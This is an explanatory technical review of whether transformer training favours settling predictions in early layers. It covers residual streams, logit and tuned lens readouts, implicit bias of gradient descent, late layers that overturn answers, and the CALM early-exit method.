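# Whether training pushes transformers to settle answers in early layers

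## The question and the terms it needs

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers, each with its own learned weights. The stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. Every token passes through all the layers, however easy the next token is to predict.

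Researchers can often read a transformer's final prediction from the vectors in its intermediate layers. One possible reason is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, favours networks that settle their answers in early layers and leave little for the later ones to do. Another is that many tokens are easy, and a network that has learned to predict them needs only a few layers. If training does favour early answers, a further question is whether it does so because they take less computation. In that case, the preference would be a speed prior, which is a weighting over solutions that favours those needing less computation time.

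### From token to prediction

The network first looks up a vector for the token, its embedding. Each layer then computes an update from the current vector and adds the update to it. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. With $h_l$ for the stream after layer $l$, and $f_l$ for the computation inside that layer,

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1}).$$

In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward step then works on each position separately. In the common pre-layer-norm design, each step normalizes its input, but the residual stream itself stays unnormalized.

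Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any point is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do this. An answer that appears at layer 10 can reach the final layer unchanged, or a later layer can overwrite it.

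After the last layer, the network normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a learned matrix that yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.69 when that probability is one half and about 0.11 when it is nine tenths. Gradient descent then computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The calculation starts at the logits, where the derivative of the loss is the token's probability minus one for the correct token and the token's probability for any other. A training step therefore tends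 to raise the correct token's logit and lower the others.

From the logits the gradient passes back through the unembedding and then down the stack. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out its course for image classifiers that have the same additive form. In the notation above, with $\mathcal{E}$ for the loss and $L$ for the number of layers,

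$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial h_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial h_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_l}\sum_{i=l+1}^{L} f_i(h_{i-1})\right).$$

The 1 in the bracket represents the direct path, which carries the gradient from the top of the stack to layer $l$ unchanged. The sum adds the influence $h_l$ has through the layers above it. Every layer therefore receives the same direct signal about how to improve the final logits, so that signal alone favors neither early nor late layers.

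At no point does this procedure score a middle layer on what it would predict.

### What it means for an answer to settle

A readout is any method that extracts a prediction from the stream at a middle layer. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding to that layer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that this assumes the remaining layers will add nothing. The tuned lens first passes the middle layer through an affine map learned for that layer. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the logit lens does not always work well, because the inner layers were not trained to be read this way. If a readout fails at layer 12, the network may have no answer yet, or it may have one in a form the readout cannot decode.

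The settling layer is the first layer from which a stated readout gives the network's final answer at every later layer. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, writes it for the logit lens as

$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : \hat v^{(\ell')} = \hat v^{(L)} \ \text{for all}\ \ell' \ge \ell\},$$

where $\hat v^{(\ell)}$ is the top-ranked token at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the last layer. Suppose a 12-layer model's readout gives "Paris" at layer 6, "France" at layer 7, and "Paris" from layer 8 to the end. The settling layer is 8, since the answer at layer 6 did not hold.

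Other definitions use the whole distribution. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), a token settles once the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions at a middle layer and the final layer falls to a fixed threshold. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same divergence with a threshold chosen separately for each architecture, so comparing the resulting depths between architectures is risky. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) records when the final token's rank under the tuned lens last crosses a chosen level.

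These measures can disagree about a single token. If "Paris" becomes the top prediction at layer 10 with a probability of 0.3 and rises to 0.9 by layer 28, it settles at layer 10 by Hu's rule but much later by a strict rule about distributions. None of the measures shows that later layers are useless after a token settles. Attention at later positions reads from the residual streams at earlier ones, so a layer that no longer changes the prediction at its own position may still compute information that helps predict later tokens.

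### Why the loss leaves the question open

A trained ten-layer transformer with residual connections is easy to make deeper without changing its predictions. If the weights of an added layer are all zero, the layer adds nothing to the residual stream and passes its input on unchanged. *Learning Identity Mappings with Residual Gates* (2016) points this out for image networks.

The same ten working layers and 22 idle layers can form different 32-layer networks. Network A has the ten working layers first, then the 22 idle layers. Network B has 20 idle layers, then the ten working layers, then two more idle layers. A token whose answer appears only in the last working layer settles at layer 10 in network A and at layer 30 in network B. The two networks give identical probabilities for every possible text, so they have identical cross-entropy loss. They also require the same amount of computation,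 because a standard transformer carries out the arithmetic of all 32 layers even where it multiplies by zero.

Training will almost never produce such a tidy pair, but less contrived networks with equal loss are also plentiful. Elhage and colleagues, who leave layer normalization out of their analysis, observe that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change the model's behavior. Such a rotation doesn't change the settling layer either, because the unembedding rotates too. Moving idle layers from the top of the stack to the bottom does change the settling layer, while the loss stays the same.

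So if trained transformers resemble network A more than network B, the cause must be the optimizer, the architecture, a regularizer or the data, rather than the comparison of final outputs.

### Where a preference could come from

An implicit bias is a tendency of the training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. For example, suppose a model has two weights and the loss $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$. Any pair that sums to 2 has zero loss, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). The gradient is always the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), the solution closest to the origin. Starting from (1, −1), it ends at (2, 0). Both endpoints have zero loss, so the starting point and the update rule determine which one gradient descent reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the general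 version for least-squares problems with more unknowns than equations, showing that an idealized, continuous form of gradient descent that starts at the origin converges to the solution with the smallest norm.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) turns this into a research programme to find a function $\mathcal{R}$ of the weights such that training, among all solutions with zero loss, ends at one that minimizes $\mathcal{R}$. For transformers, we can ask whether such a function, if one exists, increases with the settling layer. Language models do not reach zero loss on text because the next word is seldom certain, so we have to compare networks with the same loss instead.

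The choice of optimizer can change which solution training reaches. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) studies when the geometry of the method determines that solution, for several relatives of gradient descent on linear problems. According to *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy keeps drifting towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes long after the loss has become tiny. A bias may therefore still be changing a network when its loss curve looks flat. Linear predictors have no layers in which to settle an answer, though, and these theorems don't indicate whether the bias in a transformer would favour earlier or later layers.

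Architecture also affects which solution training reaches. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) finds that gradient descent takes linear networks with different architectures to different zero-loss solutions, even when they start from the same coefficients. In a transformer, the residual connections are the obvious candidates for such an effect, because they make it easy for a layer to learn to do nothing and give the gradient a direct route to earlier layers. Yet Curth and colleagues found that the residual stream becomes readable at markedly different depths in model families with similar architectures. They suspect that differences in training are responsible, but leave open what aligns the stream with the unembedding.

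The most common regularizer is weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights toward zero. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Idle layers lower this penalty, but early settling also requires them to be at the top, and the penalty doesn't depend on their position. Networks A and B have the same weights in a different order, so their penalties are equal. Weight decay alone therefore can't explain why idle layers would end up at the top rather than the bottom.

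The remaining factor is the training data. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studies models that apply the same layers repeatedly and can stop after a different number of steps for each token. A model trained on educational web pages stopped after an average of 3.58 steps for spaces, 3.81 for numerals and 4.25 for words. In a model trained on simple children's stories, numerals took the most steps. The proposed explanation is that the stories contain recurring arithmetic that benefits from extra steps, whereas numerals on web pages are often isolated and impossible to work out. The two models also differ in scale, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

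### Three claims and the evidence for each

A "bias toward early layers" can mean any of three things, and a result that supports one may not be evidence for or against the others.

The most modest claim is that answers settle early in finished models. Readouts of middle layers provide direct evidence on this, as does early exit, the practice of stopping at a middle layer and using its prediction. Even for this claim, the evidence is divided. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cited earlier work as showing that the last layers often barely update the residual stream, so that early layers determine the final prediction. Hu applied the logit lens to six open models and found that in five of them more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B, the only base model of the six, to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. Hu used only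 nine prompts, and the base model's text was atypical. In one run of 2,048 tokens, it fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that answers settle early before asking what causes it.

A stronger claim is that training favours early settling over alternatives that predict equally well. A readout of a single finished model cannot establish this, because it provides no alternatives for comparison. Researchers can track the settling layer across checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training, but the loss falls over the same period, so any movement might just be part of learning to predict better. A more informative test is to change one part of the training setup, such as the optimizer or the weight decay, and compare networks that reach the same loss.

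Curth and colleagues came fairly close to such a comparison when they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to name the relation between two people in a short family story. They updated all the weights in some runs and used LoRA in others, which trains small additional matrices, here only in the attention steps. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of the lengths they had practised on. After full fine-tuning, family relations became readable in much earlier layers, especially in the larger models, while after LoRA they stayed at about the original depth. So how training is allowed to change the weights can affect where an answer becomes readable, even when both versions learn the task. But the fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability and did worse on longer stories, so the two versions were not equally good.

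The strongest claim is that training favours less computation as such. Ordinary transformers are poorly suited to testing it because they do the same amount of computation on every token, wherever the answer settles. The settling layer doesn't measure the amount of work done either, since networks A and B each have ten working layers but their answers settle twenty layers apart. The experiments that bear on this claim use networks whose number of steps can vary. Some add a ponder cost, a term in the training loss that penalizes each step the network uses. These show what happens when computation is penalized. Showing that training favours less computation without a penalty would require leaving out the ponder cost, letting the number of steps vary, and finding that, among networks with equal loss, training still arrives at those that need fewer steps.

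## Reading predictions from middle layers with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens dates from 2020, when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried it on OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers at each position and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Nostalgebraist applied the model's unembedding after earlier layers as well as the last, and the results usually made sense. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense, but the guesses after that were of roughly the right kind. For example, one guess for the token after "model with 175" was "million". The actual next word was "billion", and GPT-2's final answer was a comma. By the middle layers, the final answer usually ranked near the top already.

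Some answers appeared much later. One test passage contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated "when people say". The model could have predicted the next word by copying the earlier phrase, but "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why predictions mostly changed so smoothly. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the stream as it is, so the same coordinates tend to persist from layer to layer. Weight decay also penalises one large change more than several small ones that add up to the same total. If the penalty is the square of each step, a single step of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two steps of 0.5 have a combined penalty of 0.5. If this is right, weight decay would favour spreading an answer over the whole depth of the network rather than completing it early. Nostalgebraist did not test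 the idea, and it fits poorly with the observation that the input token vanished abruptly from the readout after the first layer.

### The formula and one prompt

With $W_U$ for the unembedding and $\mathrm{Norm}$ for the final normalization, the model's logits, counted from any layer $l$ onward, are

$$z_L = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{i=l+1}^{L} f_i(h_{i-1})\Big).$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

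$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l).$$

A softmax converts each layer's logits into a probability distribution over the next token. The prediction trajectory is the sequence of these distributions from the first layer to the last.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, traced several prompts through GPT-2 Small, whose twelve layers he numbers from 0 to 11. In the trace that ends in "moon", the token "planet" is ahead until the feedforward step of layer 10 puts "moon" first. For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", he also looked inside layer 11, where "moon" is still the prediction after the attention step. He then added the outputs of the layer's feedforward neurons one group at a time. Five neurons push the prediction toward "the" and other common words, ten more lower the scores of wrong candidates, and the roughly 3,040 neurons outside his named groups bring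 "moon" back. A readout taken after each complete layer doesn't show these changes within layer 11. It gives "moon" after both layers 10 and 11, so by that measure the answer settles at layer 10.

For other prompts, the same model's prediction settles at different layers. "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from layer 0 onward, while "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, becomes the top prediction only at layer 11.

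### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on several other models, where Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it works badly in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta, the lens often returns the input token in more than half the layers. After the word "cat", for instance, the top prediction would be "cat" again, as if the model were predicting that every word would repeat.

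Early layers may return the input token because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The stream starts as the input token's embedding, so the unembedding gives that token a high score until the layers have changed the stream enough. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) gives this explanation for Mamba, a recurrent language model whose earliest layers return the input token even under the tuned lens. It can't be the whole explanation for every model, because GPT-2 also shares one matrix, and its early layers almost never returned the input in nostalgebraist's plots.

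The logit lens can also favour some tokens regardless of the input. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

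The logit lens can differ from the model's final answer partly because the later layers may add the same vector whatever the text. Suppose that at layer 8 "the" has a logit of 5 and "Paris" a logit of 4, and that the remaining layers always lower the logit of "the" by 2. Ignoring normalization, the model answers "Paris", by 4 to 3, but the logit lens gives "the" at layer 8 because it leaves out this constant change.

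The coordinates of the stream also change with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared how the components of the stream vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, and found that the pattern differed more between layers that were further apart. A few components with very high variance appear at some layers but not at others. The unembedding fits the coordinates of the last layer, so it can decode an earlier layer incorrectly.

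### Training the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems with a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

The vector can add the missing constant, and the matrix can translate the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the last layer. In GPT-2 Small, where the stream has 768 components, the matrix and vector together have about 590,000 learned parameters per layer.

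While the lens is training, the model's own weights stay fixed. For each layer, gradient descent looks for the $A_l$ and $b_l$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,q_l(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)\right],$$

where $p_L$ is the model's final distribution for the text $x$, $q_l$ is the distribution from the lens, and the average runs over a sample of text. Training starts from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

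The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final distribution rather than to predict the actual next token. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't reward the lens for learning facts about text that the model hasn't learned. The drawback is that the lens is trained to predict the model's final answer and is then used to find the layer where that answer first appears.

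The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens in every model compared, and it was much less biased. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave sensible predictions at layers where the logit lens gave none. Even a version of the logit lens that kept the last transformer layer in place failed in that model at layers before 21.

### Accuracy layer by layer in GPT-2 Small

Balogh ran both lenses on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and counted how often the top prediction was the actual next token. He also recorded the layer at which the tuned lens first got each token right. The last column below is the running total of the share of tokens it first got right at each layer.

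| Layer | Correct, logit lens | Correct, tuned lens | First correct here, tuned lens | Correct here or earlier, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 1.4% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 19.0% |
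| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 3.4% | 22.4% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 5.9% | 28.3% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.0% | 34.3% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.9% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 43.9% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 3.0% | 46.9% |

Under the tuned lens, accuracy is just below half its final value after layer 6, the seventh of twelve. Layers 7, 8 and 9 add about five points each. Under the logit lens, accuracy rises even later. Neither set of results suggests that the network finishes most of its work in the early layers, although both come from one small model on one kind of text.

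The tuned lens's top prediction is right at one or more layers for 46.9% of tokens, but the model's final prediction is right for only 39.0%. So for about 8% of all tokens, or one in six of those that were ever right, the correct answer ranked first at some layer and was later replaced. Some of these correct predictions will have been luck, since a readout that guesses a common word such as "the" is bound to be right now and then. The model loses nothing of value when a later layer replaces such a guess.

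The column Balogh labels "First lock-in" records the first layer that predicts the real next token, even if later layers change the prediction. The settling layer instead depends on agreement with the model's final answer. If the text continues with "Rome" and the model predicts "Paris" from layer 3 to the end, the answer settles at layer 3, but the table counts the token among the 53% that no layer gets right. The table therefore can't show how early the model settles on its mistakes, which make up 61% of its final answers.

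### Why trajectories improve gradually

The cross-entropy loss never scores a middle layer directly, so it is not obvious why the layers in between should give better and better predictions. Belrose and colleagues adapt an explanation that other researchers had worked out for image classifiers. Write $\mathcal{E}(h)$ for the loss when the final normalization and unembedding read the vector $h$ directly. At a middle layer, this is the loss of the logit lens. If the layers make only small changes to the stream, a first-order approximation gives

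$$\mathcal{E}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{E}(h_l) + \sum_{i=l+1}^{L}\left\langle f_i(h_{i-1}),\ \frac{\partial \mathcal{E}(h_{i-1})}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right\rangle.$$

Each term in the sum is negative when a layer's update points against the gradient, in a direction that improves the prediction. Training to lower the final loss therefore encourages each layer to improve on the prediction it receives. In Pythia 6.9B, the updates pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time at every layer. The alignment was weak, with cosine similarities never above 0.05 in magnitude, but the similarity between random vectors of that dimension would rarely exceed 0.0006.

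The sum treats every layer alike, so it could explain why predictions improve step by step, but not why most of the improvement would come early.

The argument depends only on residual connections, so it should also hold for networks other than transformers. Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV and found that their predictions also improved steadily with depth. Gradual improvement therefore doesn't depend on attention.

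### Answers that later layers overturn

A model's predictions can also get worse in later layers. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models text-classification problems preceded by up to 40 worked examples. In one condition the examples were labeled correctly. In the other, every text of one class was given the label of another. They used the logit lens to track each model's accuracy on a new text across its layers.

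In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong examples. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. Accuracy tended to keep rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J gave the true label for 37.4% of texts after wrong examples. When the researchers set the outputs of all layers after 16 to zero, this rose to 47.7%, while accuracy after correct examples fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

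To find the components responsible, Halawi and colleagues zeroed only the late attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step). This raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers. Zeroing only the late feedforward steps raised it to just 38.0%. Some late heads attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and raise the scores of those labels. The researchers identified five such heads on a separate toy task. Removing them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between the two conditions, while removing five random heads made little difference.

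This is good evidence that late layers can replace a readable answer, since it includes interventions on the model as well as readings. But the size of the effect varies, and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error. The drop in accuracy also need not be a malfunction, since training a model to continue text can favor continuing a pattern of wrong labels. The late heads supply the information about that pattern, so the answer isn't settled until they have acted, even if the lens can read a clear answer earlier.

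Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that models often compute the right answer to prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and that the last layers then suppress it. The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, and models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families did little better than chance. Yet linear classifiers trained on the residual stream recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers.

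Researchers used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention step shifted about 9% of the probability away from the correct count, and its feedforward step shifted another 8%. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the shift, about 7.5%, came from the final feedforward step.

The evidence doesn't fully support the claim of suppression. The averages cover only about 100 prompts, all of which the model got wrong, so the gap was certain to favour the wrong answer by the end, and the real finding is the layer where it opened. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to most prompts whatever the word, and the final layer strengthens that bias. The same shift towards "1" would help when the correct count is 1, but the sample excludes those cases because it contains only wrong answers.

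Datta and colleagues' classifiers also show only that the count is present in the stream, not that it was ever the model's answer. The classifiers were most accurate at the end of the word in question. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer, their accuracy was consistently below 80%. Halawi and colleagues note that a trained classifier can often extract information from a high-dimensional vector even when the model doesn't use it. A correct answer from the logit lens is stronger evidence, because the information at least lies along a direction that the model's unembedding uses.

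Late layers also correct wrong predictions. Balogh examined the final feedforward step of GPT-2 Small on 77,950 tokens where seven neurons that he treats as detectors of ordinary text were all active. The step moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, even though it lowered the correct token's probability by 0.02 on average.

### From readable to settled

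Finding the final answer with a lens at layer 12 does not by itself show that the model had settled its answer by then. One of the two lenses can make the answer seem settled earlier than it was, and the other can make it seem settled later.

The logit lens can miss an answer that a middle layer already contains. Suppose the answer is complete after layer 10 of a 32-layer network, but in rotated coordinates, and layer 30 only rotates them back. The logit lens would put the settling layer at 30, while a tuned lens could learn the rotation and put it at 10. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a milder case, for the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the". The mechanism that leads from "best" to "worst" is visible only in layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but becomes visible six layers earlier with the tuned lens.

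The tuned lens can add information that the model has not yet computed. This is clearest in the first row of the GPT-2 table, where no layer has run and the stream contains only the current token and its position. The logit lens is right for 0.7% of tokens there and the tuned lens for 3.5%. The difference comes from the tuned lens itself, which has learned which tokens are common, or which tend to follow one another.

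The same doubt applies to what early layers seem to predict. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that common tokens dominate the early predictions, and interprets them as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has enough context. But these guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. If a layer contained no usable information, a lens trained to minimize KL divergence would do best by always giving the average of the model's final distributions, in which common tokens rank highest.

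A lens trained to predict the model's final output may also skip intermediate steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes experiments by Gurnee and colleagues which indicate that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. The tuned lens could therefore place the settling layer too early, just as the logit lens can place it too late.

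Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on features that the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens. They then set the model's activation along each direction to its average value and ran the remaining layers. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. This is strong evidence that the lens doesn't exploit irrelevant patterns, but weaker evidence about when the model settles on an answer. The test would give the same result whether a direction already contains the answer or later layers need it to work the answer out.

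Both readouts are correlational. They show that a fixed or trained map can get the answer from a vector, but not what the rest of the network will do with that vector. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information the model relies on may also never show up as a top-ranked token. The settling layer rules out answers that later layers overturn, but an observer can find it only after the whole network has run.

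In the "Paris" example above, the later layers always subtract 2 from the logit of "the". The tuned lens can make the same subtraction at layer 8 and give the right answer without any further information about the text. But stopping the model at layer 8 and applying its own unembedding would produce "the". The answer has therefore settled by layer 8 if "settled" means that the stream contains the necessary information, but not if it means that the model could output the answer at that point.

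### Examples learned early tend to settle early

The tuned-lens study has one result that connects settling to training, and it depends on the choice of lens. Earlier work that used a nearest-neighbour readout on image classifiers had found that examples learned late in training also needed more layers. Belrose and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia 12B, which has 143 evenly spaced public checkpoints. For each multiple-choice question, they found the training step after which the model's answer no longer changed and the layer at which the answer settled in the finished model. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two.

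With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks, from 0.156 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, to 0.660 on PiQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. With the logit lens, it was weaker on eight of the tasks and negative on two. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The choice of lens can therefore change whether answers learned early appear to settle early or late, even with the same model and questions.

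The tuned-lens figures are probably more reliable, because the logit lens often fails. They also fit a weaker pattern in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025), where wrong answers tended to settle later than right ones. Of the correlations in that comparison, 97% were positive, but 80% were below 0.3.

Learning early and settling early could be linked even if training doesn't push answers toward early layers, because a simple cue that gives the answer away could make a question both quick to learn and answerable in few layers. "Learned" here also means only that the answer stopped changing. Pythia 12B finished at 53.0% accuracy on QNLI, which has two possible answers, so many of the answers it had fixed on were wrong. The correlations also use layer readings from only the final checkpoint, so they can't show whether any answer had settled at a later layer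 earlier in training.

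## Stopping early with confident adaptive language modeling and LayerSkip

With early exit, a middle layer's prediction becomes the model's output, so a wrong prediction puts a wrong word in the text. The settling layer can't serve as the stopping rule, because identifying it requires running the layers that early exit skips. The rule needs a signal, available at the middle layer, that the later layers wouldn't change the prediction.

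*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) proposed CALM, a method that decides separately for each token at which layer to stop. The researchers used Google's T5, which has an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time. CALM stops early only in the decoder. Most of the experiments used a small T5 with eight layers each in the encoder and decoder, fine-tuned for each task.

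### The exit rule

After each decoder layer, CALM computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the decoder outputs that layer's top prediction. Otherwise, the next layer runs. If the score never reaches the threshold, the decoder outputs the last layer's prediction as usual.

Schuster and colleagues compared three confidence scores. The softmax score is the gap between the two highest token probabilities at a layer, so it is 0.5 if "Paris" has 0.7 and "London" has 0.2. Computing it requires multiplying the decoder's vector by the whole unembedding, here with 32,128 tokens, after every layer. The saturation score avoids this multiplication by using the cosine similarity between the decoder's vector before and after the layer, which is close to 1 when the layer barely changes the vector's direction. The classifier score comes from a linear classifier with only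 513 parameters. The researchers trained it last, with all other weights frozen, to predict whether a layer's top token matches the final layer's.

A mistake near the start of a text can affect everything after it. When the researchers replaced a single token with a worse choice, the output diverged more the earlier the replacement came. They therefore let the threshold fall as the text grows:

$$\lambda'(\lambda,t)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\lambda+\tfrac{1}{10}e^{-\tau t/N}\right).$$

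Here $t$ is the token's position in the output, $N$ is the maximum output length, $\tau$ sets how fast the threshold falls, and the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, the threshold is 0.82 at the start, about 0.73 halfway through and 0.72 at the end. On the summarization task, trying to save more computation with a fixed threshold suddenly lowered similarity to the full model's output by more than 10 points. The falling threshold offered useful intermediate settings.

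### States for the skipped layers

Early exits complicate attention because, at each layer, a new token attends to the vectors that earlier tokens had when they entered that layer. If an earlier token exited at layer 2, it has no vectors of its own for the layers above. CALM copies its layer-2 vector to the skipped layers, and each of them applies its own attention matrices to the copy.

To test the copying separately from the confidence scores, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle that exits at the first layer whose answer matches the last layer's. On news summaries, the oracle used an average of 1.53 of the eight layers and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. The score fell to 23.02 when the researchers instead copied the keys and values that the exit layer had already computed, so the copying must happen before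 the attention matrices are applied.

The oracle scores close to the full model, which suggests that the skipped layers compute little that later tokens depend on, perhaps because every token can also attend to the encoder's representation of the whole article. The figure of 1.53 is only a lower bound on the average settling layer, because the oracle stops at the first layer that agrees with the final one, even if a later layer would have changed the prediction before the final layer restored it.

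### Calibrating the threshold

A user of CALM chooses a tolerance $\delta$, and calibration finds the threshold. Under textual consistency, $\delta$ limits the average difference between the early-exit output and the full model's output. Under risk consistency, it limits how much worse the early-exit output may score against reference answers.

Calibration starts from a high threshold and works downward on a sample of $n$ prompts. At each threshold it computes the average difference $\hat E(\lambda)$ and then

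$$p = e^{-2n\,\max(0,\ \delta-\hat E(\lambda))^2},$$

which bounds the probability of so low an average if the true one exceeded $\delta$. If $p$ is at most 0.05, the threshold passes and the next lower one gets its turn. At the first failure the search ends and returns the last threshold that passed. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and the tolerance is 0.1. An average difference of 0.06 gives $p = 0.04$ and passes. An average of 0.07 gives $p = 0.17$ and fails, although it lies below the tolerance. In practice, the researchers used a sharper bound that wastes less of the tolerance.

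This guarantees, with at least 95% probability over the choice of calibration prompts, that the average difference on new prompts of the same kind stays within $\delta$, though a single output can differ by much more. The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, because a poor score only raises the threshold until the model stops saving computation. For example, with the saturation score, the decoder used all eight layers on summaries at a textual tolerance of 0.1.

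### Layers used and speed-ups in 2022

The softmax score usually allowed the earliest exits. With textual consistency it gave these results:

| Task | Average output length | Layers used, tolerance 0.1 | Speed-up | Layers used, tolerance 0.25 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 82 tokens | 5.73 of 8 | 1.41× | 2.62 of 8 | 2.57× |
| English–French translation (WMT15) | 39 tokens | 3.35 of 8 | 2.01× | 1.76 of 8 | 2.83× |
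| Questions about a given passage (SQuAD) | 5 tokens | 1.65 of 8 | 1.63× | 1.03 of 8 | 1.88× |

The largest speed-up was 3.53×, on summarization with a risk tolerance of 0.05. The gain on SQuAD is modest because the answers are short, so much of the time goes to the encoder, which CALM does not change. In the examples Schuster and colleagues inspected, the tokens that needed many layers often began a sentence or were verbs.

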